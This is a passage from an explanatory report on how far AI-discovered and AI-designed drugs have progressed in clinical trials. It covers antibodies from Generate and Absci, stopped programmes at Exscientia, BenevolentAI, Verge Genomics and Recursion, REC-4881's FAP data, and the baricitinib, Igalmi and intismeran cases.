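Other companies have made similar improvements. GSK's depemokimab, an antibody against IL-5 that isn't usually listed as an AI drug, also combines tight binding with a long half-life. Injected twice a year, it roughly halved the rate of asthma attacks in Phase 3, according to Fierce Biotech's *GSK's long-acting asthma drug halved attacks in phase 3*. Uniquity Bio's solrikitug, which binds TSLP, was more potent than tezepelumab in several laboratory tests, according to AJMC's *Solrikitug Shows Promise as Next-Generation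 Anti-TSLP Therapy in Asthma, COPD* (2025). Upstream Bio plans to start Phase 3 trials of verekitug, which blocks the TSLP receptor, in early 2027, with injections every three months, according to The Biotech Times' *Upstream Bio plans dual Phase 3 trials for verekitug in 2027* (2026).

AI may have made the work faster. Generate's chief executive, Mike Nally, said GB-0895 had advanced to Phase 3 "within just four years". The antibody took two rounds of design, which is very few. But the company also saved time by choosing a proven target and skipping Phase 2, and a company without AI could have done both.

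### ABS-101: an antibody designed from scratch

Absci took on a harder design problem with ABS-101, an antibody for inflammatory bowel disease. It binds TL1A, a signalling protein involved in the disease. Absci (2024) explained that its scientists give a model the target's structure and choose the patch they want the antibody to bind. The model designs antibodies for that patch, and other models then improve them. The company says it went from the target to promising antibodies in just over 12 months and chose ABS-101 from three leading candidates.

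ABS-101 was a new molecule against a known target, TL1A. Roche and Merck were already developing TL1A antibodies, and ABS-101 was at least as potent as both antibodies in Absci's laboratory tests, according to GEN's *Absci Eyes Busy 2025 as Lead AI-Designed Candidate Heads for Clinic*.

Absci began a placebo-controlled Phase 1 trial of ABS-101 in healthy volunteers in May 2025. At the time, Absci (2025) said that the drug might need only one injection every three months. In the interim results that November, ABS-101 had a longer half-life than first-generation TL1A antibodies, and there were no serious adverse events. The immune system sometimes makes antibodies against an unfamiliar protein, but Absci (2025) saw no sign that this affected how long the drug lasted. Absci gave no figure for the half-life in the November announcement and did not repeat that quarterly injections might be enough.

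In the same announcement, Absci said it would look for a partner to take over ABS-101 instead of running later trials itself, and would spend the money on another antibody, ABS-201. Absci presented this as a business decision, which is plausible for a company with about $150 million competing against Roche and Merck. Still, the decision suggests that the results were not good enough for Absci to want to pay for the next trial. A tracker could reasonably count ABS-101 as either a Phase 1 success or a discontinued programme. The trial showed that people can tolerate an antibody that AI designed from scratch, but a trial in healthy volunteers can't test whether it treats bowel disease.

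### Other AI-designed antibodies in human trials

At least three more antibodies from these two companies had reached human trials by late 2026. Other companies are also working on AI-designed antibodies, so the total is probably higher.

| Antibody | Company | Target and use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-201 | Absci | Prolactin receptor, for pattern hair loss | Early trial under way |
| GB-0669 | Generate | Part of the coronavirus spike protein, to prevent COVID-19 | Reached human trials, then paused for commercial reasons |
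| Unnamed | Generate | IL-13, an inflammatory signal | Phase 1 in healthy volunteers as of February 2026 |

ABS-201 should be the first of the three to have data on whether it works. In June, Absci (2026) reported that volunteers had tolerated single doses well and that the drug's half-life was at least 65 days, which could allow a schedule of two or three injections over six months. The company expected the first data on hair growth before the end of 2026 and full results in early 2027. It also planned a Phase 2 trial in endometriosis.

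GB-0669 binds a part of the spike protein that changes little between variants of the virus. Generate's researchers used machine learning to find antibodies that could bind there, according to BioWorld's *Generate Biomedicines Inc*. The company also planned to start human trials in 2026 of GB-4362, an antibody that binds a drug instead of a protein. Some cancer treatments use an antibody to carry a poison called MMAE to the tumour, and GB-4362 is meant to bind any MMAE that leaks into the rest of the body.

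## Programmes stopped at Exscientia, BenevolentAI, Verge Genomics and Recursion

Zasocitinib, rentosertib and GB-0895 are among the AI programmes that have gone furthest, but many others have ended. Between 2022 and 2025, four of the best-known companies in the field, or their partners, stopped at least seven programmes that had reached human trials. The reasons matter when judging AI, because a drug that does nothing for patients is evidence against the idea behind it, while one dropped to save money might have worked.

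| Programme | Company | What AI did | Stage | Main reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia, Sumitomo | Designed the molecule | Phase 1 | Missed Sumitomo's criteria; details undisclosed |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Designed the molecule | Phase 1/2 | Useful dose probably too close to a harmful one |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Chose the target | Phase 2a | No benefit to patients |
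| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | Chose the target | Early trial | Unclear |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Picked out an existing compound | Phase 2 | No lasting benefit |
| REC-2282 | Recursion | Picked out an existing compound | Phase 2/3 | Unlikely to show a benefit |
| REC-3964 | Recursion | Helped find a new compound | Phase 2 | Business decision |

### DSP-1181: the first AI-designed drug in human trials

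In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181 was about to enter Phase 1. They presented it as the first AI-designed drug to reach human trials. The drug, meant for obsessive-compulsive disorder, activates 5-HT1A, a serotonin receptor that psychiatric drugs had acted on for decades.

Exscientia's software proposed compounds, predicted their properties and ranked them. Chemists made the highest-ranked ones, and the test results went back into the models for the next round. The companies made about 350 compounds and had a candidate in under a year, compared with what they said was an industry average of four and a half years.

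Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 in 2022, saying only that the Phase 1 trial had not met its criteria. The drug may have had a side effect, or it may not have stayed in the blood long enough to be the long-acting medicine the companies wanted. The trial did not test whether the drug helps people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

By then chemists were also arguing about how new DSP-1181 was. The Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known chemical substances, compared early AI-designed drugs with older compounds and found that DSP-1181 has the same basic framework as haloperidol, an antipsychotic from the 1960s. Critics took this to mean that the software had rearranged a familiar drug.

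DSP-1181's resemblance to haloperidol isn't surprising. Its target, 5-HT1A, belongs to one of the receptor families that drug companies have studied most thoroughly, so a model trained on published compounds will tend to generate familiar structures. Human chemists often start from known drugs too, and a small change can alter what a molecule does. Haloperidol mainly blocks dopamine receptors, while DSP-1181 activates a serotonin receptor. DSP-1181 still counts as AI-designed if software did much of the optimising. But the resemblance makes its discovery in a year less impressive, because a relative of a known drug is easier to find than a new kind of drug.

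### EXS-21546: too narrow a margin

Exscientia's next well-known candidate, EXS-21546, was a cancer drug. Tumours can surround themselves with adenosine, a molecule that suppresses immune cells by acting on their A2A receptors. Exscientia designed EXS-21546 to block those receptors so that the immune system would attack the tumour again. Several other companies were trying the same approach, so AI had not found the target.

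The first trial, in healthy volunteers, was followed by a Phase 1/2 trial in people with kidney or lung cancer, who were to take the drug with an established immunotherapy. Exscientia ended that trial in October 2023 because it had concluded from its own data and competitors' results that the drug would have to block the receptor almost all the time to work. A dose high enough to do that would probably have been too close to the dose at which side effects became a problem.

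*When Innovation Becomes Narrative*, an essay critical of AI drug companies, calls EXS-21546 "a Phase 1 failure" and treats it as the first AI-designed molecule in trials, although DSP-1181 was earlier. "Failure" needs some qualification, because Exscientia stopped on a forecast about the balance of benefit and harm, before it had properly tested whether the drug shrank tumours. Nobody will find out whether that forecast was right. The decision still counts against the programme, since careful molecular design is meant to leave a wide margin between the dose that helps and the dose that harms.

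### BEN-2293: a clear failure in eczema

BEN-2293 is the clearest case of an AI-chosen target that failed. BenevolentAI, a London company, built software that ranks drug targets using a large network of linked facts from scientific papers, genetic studies and other databases. For eczema, the software identified the Trk receptors, which are found on nerve cells and other cells and respond to growth factors. BenevolentAI reasoned that blocking all three types of Trk receptor would treat both the itch and the inflammation, and developed BEN-2293 as an ointment to block them.

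The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 91 people with mild to moderate eczema to BEN-2293 or a placebo ointment for four weeks. In April 2023 BenevolentAI reported that the drug was safe but had done no better than placebo against either symptom. The company stopped developing it for eczema.

Because the trial had a placebo group and the drug caused no serious safety problems, the most likely explanation for the result is that the drug had no effect. The Trk receptors may matter less in eczema than the software's ranking suggested, which would be a failure of the AI-chosen target. Or the ointment may not have blocked them well enough in the skin, which would be a failure of the molecule or of the way patients used it.

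An ordinary Phase 2 failure nearly wiped out BenevolentAI's value because investors had taken the drug as a test of the company's whole method. The company had once been worth $2 billion. According to Fortune, its shares fell by more than 80% on the news, two rounds of layoffs followed, and by early 2025 it was worth about $13 million. Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, reported that BenevolentAI restructured again in December 2024 and left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 before merging with Osaka Holdings.

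### VRG50635: a target from the tissue of ALS patients

Verge Genomics, a Californian company, tried to improve on animal models by starting with human tissue. Its researchers measured gene activity in brain and spinal cord tissue from people who had died with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Machine-learning software then looked for groups of genes whose activity had changed together and for a protein that might control them. This analysis led the company to PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and dispose of waste. Academic researchers had already found separate evidence linking the enzyme to ALS in experiments on patients' cells.

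VRG50635 blocks the enzyme PIKfyve. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks and reports that it failed to move beyond an early-stage trial. No detailed results have come to light, so it's impossible to tell whether the drug blocked the enzyme in patients' nerve cells and made no difference, which would count against the target, or never blocked it well enough to test the idea. Timing may also explain the failure, because tissue from people who have died shows the end of a disease, and some of the changes in it may be consequences of the damage rather than causes.

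### How Recursion uses photographs of cells

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, starts with photographs of cells rather than a target or a molecule. The method relies on disease often changing how a cell looks, sometimes in ways too subtle for a person to notice.

Robots put small samples of human cells into plates with many tiny wells. Researchers switch off a gene in some wells to imitate a genetic disease, add a compound to others, and do both in others. Dyes make the parts of each cell visible, and a microscope takes a high-resolution picture. Software then turns the picture into a long list of numbers describing features such as the cells' size, shape and texture. Early versions measured features that programmers had defined, while later ones use neural networks that learn from the images which features to measure.

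The lists let the software compare cells mathematically. Suppose **h** is the average list for healthy cells, **d** is the average for diseased cells, and **x** is the list for diseased cells treated with some compound. One simple way to score the compound is

rescue = (**x** − **d**) · (**h** − **d**) ÷ |**h** − **d**|²

A score of 0 means the compound did not make the cells look any healthier, and a score of 1 means it moved them the full distance in the direction of healthy cells. The compound may also have moved them in another direction, which suggests it has other effects on them. A good hit has a score near 1 and causes few other changes.

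Software can also use the pictures to compare genes. If switching off either of two genes changes cells in the same way, the two probably take part in the same process. Recursion repeats this for every gene to build what it calls maps of biology, which may suggest new targets. It made one map in human nerve cells with the drug maker Genentech and its parent company, Roche. Recursion (2026) announced that Genentech had moved the first target from that collaboration into early drug discovery in August 2026. Any medicine from it is therefore many years away.

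Fortune reported in 2025 that Recursion could run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, had worked with 50 types of human cells, and had completed more than 300 million experiments. The company had also built the largest supercomputer of any drug company. More experiments let the software find weaker patterns, but they do not make cells in a plastic well better at predicting how a drug will work in patients.

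### REC-994: from a safety result to discontinuation

Recursion grew out of REC-994. In 2013 its co-founder Chris Gibson was a graduate student at the University of Utah, working on cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. The clusters can leak and cause strokes. More than a million people may have the disease, and there is no drug for it.

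Gibson used the image-analysis program CellProfiler to look for compounds that made diseased cells resemble healthy ones. He found two, vitamin D and Tempol, a long-known antioxidant that became REC-994. He then took leave from medical school to found Recursion with his professor, Dean Li, and a friend, Blake Borgeson. Gibson had used software to identify an existing compound, so REC-994 was AI-discovered in the wider sense but not AI-designed.

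Recursion tested REC-994 against placebo in a Phase 2 trial of 62 people. In September 2024 the company announced that the drug was safe and well tolerated, which was the trial's main question. Brain scans gave some sign that the malformations were shrinking, but neither the patients nor their doctors reported any improvement. Recursion's shares fell by nearly 17% on the day of the announcement. In February 2025 the company released more detailed results that suggested better day-to-day functioning, though the differences were not statistically significant. Gibson told Fortune he was encouraged.

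In May 2025 Recursion stopped the programme. Patients had continued to take the drug after the main trial, and the longer follow-up did not confirm the earlier signs of benefit.

The early signs of benefit may have been due to chance, since a small trial that measures scans, symptoms and functioning has many opportunities to produce one encouraging result. Recursion was right to wait for the longer-term results. When they disappointed, it dropped the drug on which Gibson had founded the company.

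### REC-2282, REC-3964 and the merger with Exscientia

Recursion ended two other clinical programmes in May 2025. One was REC-2282, an existing cancer compound that Recursion had licensed after its cell images suggested a use in neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disease that causes non-cancerous tumours in the nervous system. The trial tested whether patients' tumours stayed stable for six months. Early results suggested that it was unlikely to succeed, so the programme ended mainly for lack of benefit to patients.

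REC-3964, by contrast, was a new molecule that blocks a toxin made by *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often returns after treatment. The drug was meant to prevent the infection from returning. Recursion stopped the programme soon after the Phase 2 trial began, citing its own priorities and changes in how doctors treat the infection. The trial did not show whether REC-3964 works, so its end is not much evidence for or against AI.

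This happened six months after Recursion completed its merger with Exscientia. On paper, the two companies complemented each other, since Recursion looked for new biology and Exscientia designed molecules. Both had lost much of their value. Exscientia was worth $2.9 billion when it went public in 2021, and Recursion paid about $630 million for it, according to *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*. Recursion's own value had fallen from $7 billion to about $2.1 billion in four years. It lost $464 million in 2024 on revenue of $59 million.

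With so many programmes and such large losses, the combined company was always likely to drop some drugs. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the decision to shelve three was "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger, while Rogelberg described it as a cost-cutting effort. Both can be true, because "data-driven" fits REC-994 and REC-2282, which had disappointing data, and cost-cutting fits REC-3964, which had hardly any data.

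In June 2025 Recursion laid off about a fifth of its staff. It cut more jobs in 2026, and its research spending fell to $90 million in the second quarter of that year, from $129 million a year earlier. Gibson handed the job of chief executive to Najat Khan, who had run research and development.

Much of Recursion's remaining pipeline came from Exscientia, including three cancer drugs, REC-617, REC-3565 and REC-4539, all in early trials and aimed at proteins that other companies were also studying. Recursion also has REC-1245, a cancer drug that came from its own maps. In August 2026 the company was preparing a first trial of REC-7735, which it calls AI-designed. This drug blocks a mutated enzyme common in breast cancer and other tumours while largely sparing the normal form. Recursion says it took ten months and 242 compounds to get from the first hit to the candidate, which is fast, though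 DSP-1181 was also fast.

### REC-4881: promising results without a control group

REC-4881 is Recursion's most advanced drug and the only one of its early programmes still running. It treats familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited disease in which hundreds or thousands of polyps grow in the bowel. Without treatment, nearly everyone with FAP develops bowel cancer, often before the age of 40. Surgeons therefore usually remove the colon when patients are in their early twenties, but polyps keep growing in the rectum and upper bowel. Recursion estimates that more than 50,000 people in the United States and five large European countries have the disease. No drug is currently approved for it. The painkiller celecoxib was once approved for FAP in the United States, but its maker gave up that approval in 2011 without completing the trial meant to confirm the benefit.

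A fault in a gene called APC causes FAP, which makes the disease well suited to Recursion's method. Researchers switched off APC in human cells, and the software compared more than a thousand features of the diseased and healthy cells. It then searched thousands of compounds for those that made the diseased cells look healthy again. One of the best was a drug that Takeda had made and tested in people with tumours. It blocks MEK1 and MEK2, two enzymes that pass on signals for cells to grow. Recursion licensed the drug and named it REC-4881. In mice with a similar genetic fault, it reduced the number of polyps more than celecoxib did, according to slides from Recursion (2025).

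AI found a new use for REC-4881, an existing molecule that it had not designed. Nobody had tested a MEK inhibitor in people with FAP before, although scientists already knew that the growth signals these drugs block are active in bowel tumours. No regulator has approved REC-4881 for any use. If the FDA approved it, it would be a new drug on the US market and the first approved new molecule to count as AI-discovered, but it would not add to the number of AI-designed drugs.

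Recursion reported the main results so far in *Positive Phase 1b/2 Results from Ongoing REC-4881 TUPELO Trial* (2025). Patients took 4 mg of REC-4881 once a day for 12 weeks, then stopped for 12 weeks. Doctors examined the bowel with a camera before, during and after this period. The main endpoint was the change in polyp burden, the sum of the diameters of all visible polyps.

| | Week 13, end of treatment | Week 25, after 12 weeks off the drug |
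|---|---|---|
| Patients included | 12 | 11 |
| Patients whose polyp burden fell | 9 (75%) | 9 (82%) |
| Median change in polyp burden | −43% | −53% |
| Patients whose upper-bowel disease improved by at least one stage | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The 43% and 53% figures in reports on the drug come from the same dose and the same trial, with the second measured in nearly the same people three months later. The higher median doesn't establish that polyps kept shrinking after patients stopped the drug, which would be surprising. With 11 or 12 patients, one dropout or one uncertain measurement can move the median by several percentage points. The safer reading is that most of the improvement remained after three months.

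The median reduction was also 43% in an earlier report on the first six patients. Five of them had reductions of 31% to 82%, while the sixth had a substantial increase (BioPharma Boardroom, *Recursion Reports Promising Early Results from Phase 2 TUPELO Trial of REC-4881*, 2025). The median did not shrink when the number of patients doubled, which is mildly reassuring.

The larger weakness is that every patient in Phase 2 took the drug, and both they and their doctors knew it. In 2022 Recursion expected to run a double-blind, placebo-controlled Phase 2 trial, and the title of its *TUPELO Trial* (2023) still described that design. But only the first part of the study, a short safety test, had a placebo group. Placebo-controlled trials are harder to recruit for in a rare disease, which may be why the company changed the plan.

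The trial had no control group, so Recursion uses medical records for comparison. They come from an Amsterdam hospital's registry of about 200 people with FAP, 55 of whom would have met the trial's main entry criteria. Without treatment, polyp burden grew in 87% of those people, stayed stable in 10% and fell modestly in 3%. The median increase was 28% a year. If the trial's patients had been like the people in the registry, fewer than one of the 12 would have improved without the drug, whereas nine improved with it.

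This comparison makes it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance, but it can't show how large the real effect is. Doctors who know that a patient is taking a promising drug may measure polyps a little differently, or miss small ones. Registry patients were examined during ordinary care, on different schedules and by different doctors. In a trial of celecoxib published in 2000, polyp burden fell by about 5% in the placebo group over six months, so polyps in untreated trial patients don't necessarily grow steadily as they did in the registry. The analysis also excludes anyone who took less than 75% of the planned doses. If people who felt unwell on the drug stopped early, the results apply only to those who could tolerate it.

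Recursion also points out that other experimental FAP drugs reduced polyp burden by 17% to 29% after a year. Those figures come from separate trials with different patients, so the comparison is weak.

Safety may decide how useful the drug is. Of the 19 patients in the safety analysis, 18 had at least one side effect that the investigators linked to the drug. Most side effects were mild or moderate, but three patients had severe ones. The most common were an acne-like rash and raised blood levels of a muscle enzyme. Oncologists accept such side effects in people with advanced cancer, but they are harder to accept in a healthy-looking 20-year-old who might need treatment for decades. The trial at first admitted only people aged 55 or older, which Drug Discovery and Development noted limits how far the results apply to the wider population with FAP, who are mostly younger. Recursion has since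 opened the trial to adults from 18 and added a group on a different dosing schedule, which could reduce side effects if the benefit lasts through breaks in treatment.

Recursion began talks with the FDA in the first half of 2026 about what it would need to show for approval. It scheduled a presentation of new Phase 2 data at a specialist meeting on 2 November. *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026) reported on 18 November that the company and the agency had agreed on the design of a Phase 3 trial meant to support an application. The trial will use a new endpoint based on adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and should start in the second half of 2027.

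The agreement makes Recursion less likely to run a long trial and then learn that the FDA does not accept what it measured. It doesn't mean that the FDA thinks the drug works. On this schedule, results before 2029 seem unlikely, which puts REC-4881 at least level with rentosertib and well behind zasocitinib. Recursion's cash should last long enough to get the trial well under way. In October the company raised $200 million and said its cash would last into 2029, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026). Two months earlier it had expected the cash to run out in early 2028.

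### What the failures have in common, and the companies' reply

In the three programmes that most clearly failed to help patients, AI had chosen the drug's target or the disease to treat. BenevolentAI's software chose the Trk receptors as a target for eczema, and image analysis matched REC-994 and REC-2282 to their diseases. There is no sign that a poor molecule caused any of the three failures. VRG50635 may be a fourth case, if its trial tested the target properly. So far there is no proof that AI makes these choices better than people do.

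None of the seven programmes is publicly known to have stopped because it seriously harmed patients. The two drugs that Exscientia's software designed, DSP-1181 and EXS-21546, come closest to a safety or dosing problem. Development of both ended in early trials, the stage at which better-designed molecules should have an advantage. Two cases are too few to refute that advantage, but they show that a company may still drop a candidate that software produced quickly.

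The companies reply that most conventional drugs fail too. Gibson used to tell his team that if 80% of Recursion's drugs failed in trials, "we are twice as good as the industry average", since the usual estimate is that 90% fail. Even at a 20% success rate, Recursion's four early programmes (the three it stopped and REC-4881) would produce 0.8 approvals on average, so losing three of them is not surprising. It would also be unfair to judge AI by a list of drugs chosen because they failed.

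But the same argument applies to the companies' successes. One encouraging trial of 12 people is too little to show that Recursion's method works if three failures are too few to show that it doesn't. Recursion nevertheless called the REC-4881 data the "first clinical validation" of its technology. The companies had also promised much more than slightly better odds. In Recursion's early days, Gibson often predicted 100 drugs in ten years. Part of the disappointment comes from such forecasts.

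Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, offered a second defence, telling Rogelberg that high interest rates had dried up funding for biotech companies in general. This helps to explain the layoffs, the merger and probably the end of REC-3964, but not the end of BEN-2293, which failed against placebo. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who has worked with AI drug companies, gave Rogelberg a less flattering explanation: most of them speed up only one early step, such as finding a drug-like molecule, and still have to complete every later step.

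Outsiders could test these explanations better if companies published the results of the drugs they stop. The eczema trial produced useful evidence about Trk receptors, even though it ruined BenevolentAI. Sumitomo's short statement about DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, contained almost no useful information. Six years after the drug was announced, nobody outside the two companies can say what went wrong with it.

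## Baricitinib, Igalmi and intismeran: products in which AI did part of the work

Three products look like exceptions to the claim that the FDA has approved no AI-designed drugs. In 2022, a year before BenevolentAI's eczema ointment failed, the FDA approved another company's arthritis pill, baricitinib, to treat COVID-19, a use that BenevolentAI's software had helped to find. The FDA also approved Igalmi, a sedative film for agitation, that year. The cancer treatment intismeran has not been approved, but it succeeded in Phase 3 in 2026, and software chooses part of its content for each patient.

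| Product | What AI did | AI-designed? | AI-discovered? | FDA status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Helped researchers pick out an existing drug | No | Only if repurposed drugs count | Approved May 2022 |
| Igalmi | Suggested a new use for an old sedative, by its maker's account | No | Only if repurposed drugs count | Approved April 2022 |
| Intismeran | Chooses which tumour mutations each patient's treatment encodes | Arguably | Arguably | Not approved |

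### How BenevolentAI picked baricitinib

Eli Lilly sells baricitinib as Olumiant. The American company Incyte discovered the molecule, and the FDA approved it for rheumatoid arthritis in 2018. It blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two close relatives of the psoriasis target TYK2, which weakens several of the signals that cause inflammation.

In early 2020, BenevolentAI's researchers looked for an approved drug that might treat infection with the new coronavirus. They searched the company's network of linked facts for human proteins that the virus might need to infect lung cells. Many viruses enter cells by endocytosis, in which the cell's outer membrane folds around a particle and pulls it inside. The enzyme AAK1 helps control this process, so a drug that blocked AAK1 might keep the virus out.

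The network contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked the enzyme strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs that would probably have caused serious side effects at the dose needed. Baricitinib looked better because an ordinary daily dose of 2 or 4 mg should put enough of it in the blood to block AAK1. Peter Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI set out this reasoning in a letter to *The Lancet* in early February 2020. They suggested testing whether baricitinib could both keep the virus out of patients' cells and reduce inflammation.

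The idea was not obvious. JAK inhibitors such as baricitinib weaken the body's response to interferon, one of its main defences against viruses, and can cause blood clots, which soon turned out to be common in severe COVID-19. Some rheumatologists warned in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that baricitinib might do more harm than good.

BenevolentAI's team later called its method "expert-augmented". The software gathered and ranked the evidence, while people decided what to ask it, judged the answers and weighed the side effects.

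### Three trials and their effect on deaths

Three large trials tested baricitinib in people hospitalized with COVID-19. The US government ran ACTT-2, in which everyone also took the antiviral remdesivir. Lilly ran COV-BARRIER, which added baricitinib or a placebo to usual care. RECOVERY, a British trial, was by far the largest, and about 95% of its patients were already taking a steroid.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days, with baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days, without it |
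|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

ACTT-2 met its main endpoint, but the benefit was modest, with a median recovery time of seven days instead of eight. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its main endpoint, which combined death with a need for more breathing support. Deaths alone were clearly lower on baricitinib, but statisticians treat a trial's other results with caution when it misses its main endpoint.

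RECOVERY found a 13% lower death rate with baricitinib (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%). Combining that result with those of eight other trials of JAK inhibitors gave a 20% reduction. The benefit is therefore real but probably smaller than COV-BARRIER had suggested.

The FDA first allowed doctors to use baricitinib for COVID-19 in November 2020, under an emergency use authorisation, which is temporary and requires less evidence than an approval. Until July 2021, the authorisation covered only patients who were also taking remdesivir. In May 2022 the FDA gave full approval for adults in hospital with COVID-19 who need oxygen or a ventilator, based on the ACTT-2 and COV-BARRIER trials.

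Emergency authorisation came nine months after the *Lancet* letter, and full approval came 27 months after it. Most of that speed came from repurposing. Lilly was already making the drug and had years of safety data from arthritis patients, so nobody had to invent a molecule or test it in animals. The pandemic also filled hospitals with people who could join a trial, and their outcomes were known within a month.

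### Was the software right for the right reason?

Baricitinib probably saves lives mainly by reducing inflammation, rather than by keeping the virus out of cells, which was BenevolentAI's original reason for choosing it. The steroid dexamethasone and the arthritis drug tocilizumab, which also calm the immune system, lowered deaths in RECOVERY too. In a 2021 experiment on infected macaques, baricitinib reduced inflammation in the lungs but not the amount of virus. BenevolentAI's researchers and their collaborators found that the drug reduced infection in small clusters of human liver cells, so it may also act on the virus, but the evidence for this in patients is weak.

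Other researchers were also close to the anti-inflammatory idea. Doctors in China began a small trial of ruxolitinib, another JAK1 and JAK2 inhibitor, within days of the *Lancet* letter. Someone would probably have tried baricitinib before long without BenevolentAI. But BenevolentAI named a JAK inhibitor that worked, which was not guaranteed, since a later Phase 3 trial of ruxolitinib in COVID-19 found no benefit.

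BenevolentAI also published its prediction before anyone had tested it, and large randomised trials then showed that the drug prevents deaths. Few claims about AI in medicine have such good evidence. But this evidence supports a fairly narrow use of AI, which is helping experts search published research. AI did not design baricitinib, though calling the drug "AI-repurposed" is accurate if the researchers share the credit.

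### Igalmi: an old sedative in a new form

Igalmi is a thin film containing dexmedetomidine that patients place under the tongue or behind the lower lip. It treats sudden agitation in adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. BioXcel Therapeutics, the Connecticut company that developed it, says AI identified this use by connecting what scientists knew about the causes of agitation with what they knew about existing drugs.

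BioXcel tested the film in two Phase 3 trials, SERENITY I in schizophrenia and SERENITY II in bipolar disorder, each with about 380 patients. Staff scored agitation from 5 to 35 by rating five signs, such as hostility and tension. The main endpoint was the change in score after two hours. In both trials, scores started at about 18 and fell by about 10 points on the higher dose, 9 on the lower dose and 5 on placebo.

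The benefit was clear and began within about half an hour. The most common side effect was sleepiness, which affected more than 20% of patients on the drug and 6% on placebo. The drug can also lower blood pressure and slow the heart, so the FDA requires a health professional to supervise its use. According to the label, nobody has established whether the film is safe and effective beyond 24 hours after the first dose.

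Much of the idea was already known. The FDA approved dexmedetomidine in 1999 as an infusion for sedating patients in intensive care, and doctors had since used it to calm patients with agitated delirium. They knew it worked by reducing the release of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that keeps the brain alert. In the 1980s, psychiatrists had tried treating mania with clonidine, an older drug that acts on the same receptors. Dexmedetomidine had also been given through the lining of the mouth, in a gel that the FDA approved in 2015 for owners to put on the gums of dogs frightened by loud noises.

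BioXcel showed that a small dose in a convenient film could calm psychiatric patients without an injection. That was useful, but formulation chemists and clinical researchers did most of the work. The evidence for AI's role comes largely from the company itself. BenevolentAI described its reasoning in a medical journal before the trials, but no comparable early prediction by BioXcel has come to light. A psychiatrist who knew the intensive care literature could plausibly have had the same idea.

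Igalmi therefore counts as an AI-repurposed drug only if one accepts BioXcel's account, and it is not AI-designed by any definition. Trackers that count only new molecules leave out Igalmi and baricitinib because both active ingredients were already on the US market. Baricitinib alone is enough to disprove a broader claim such as "AI has never led to an FDA approval".

### Intismeran: from biopsy to dose

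Intismeran autogene is harder to classify. Moderna and Merck are developing it for people who have had surgery for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that often returns. Reports usually call it a cancer vaccine, although it treats people who already have the disease.

Cancer cells carry mutations that healthy cells lack, and some of these change the cells' proteins. Cells display short fragments of their proteins on their surface, where immune cells check them. An altered fragment that the immune system can recognise as foreign is called a neoantigen. Intismeran is meant to train a patient's immune system to recognise the neoantigens of their tumour and attack any cancer cells left after surgery.

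A laboratory first sequences DNA from a piece of the tumour and a blood sample, then compares the two to separate the cancer's mutations from the variants the patient was born with. Melanomas often have hundreds of mutations, but most are useless as targets. The tumour may make too little of the altered protein, or fragments of the protein may not fit the molecules that display them, which vary from person to person.

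An algorithm then predicts which mutations are most likely to provoke an immune response and selects up to 34, according to a Moderna executive quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy* (2026). Moderna makes a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA) that encodes the selected fragments and packs it into tiny fat droplets for injection. The patient's cells read the mRNA and make the fragments, which the immune system learns to recognise. The mRNA soon breaks down and does not become part of the patient's DNA, according to a Merck background document (2026).

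In the Phase 3 trial, patients received 1 mg of intismeran every three weeks, for up to nine doses, according to AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026). They also received Merck's pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for about a year. The two drugs should complement each other, because pembrolizumab releases a brake on immune cells and intismeran gives those cells specific targets.

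### The melanoma trials

The Phase 2b trial, KEYNOTE-942, compared intismeran plus pembrolizumab with pembrolizumab alone in 157 people. The main measure was the hazard ratio for recurrence or death, where 1 means no difference between the groups and 0.5 means these events happen at half the rate with intismeran added. MarketWatch's *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026) gives the ratio as 0.56 after about two years and 0.51 after five.

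| Phase 2b result after five years | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence or death | 0.51 | 0.294 to 0.887 |
| Distant spread or death | 0.411 | 0.200 to 0.843 |
| Death from any cause | 0.471 | 0.165 to 1.345 |

The figures on recurrence and spread come from OncLive (2026), and the figure on deaths comes from a June announcement by Merck (2026). The benefit lasted, but the intervals are wide because the trial was small. The interval for deaths includes 1, so the trial did not establish that intismeran helps people live longer. Patients and doctors also knew who was getting the added treatment.

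INTerpath-001, the Phase 3 trial, addressed both weaknesses. It enrolled 1,137 people after surgeons had completely removed their stage IIB to IV melanomas. About two-thirds received intismeran and the rest received placebo injections, all alongside pembrolizumab. In August 2026 the companies announced that, at a planned interim analysis, the trial had met its main endpoint (time without recurrence) and an important secondary endpoint (time without distant spread).

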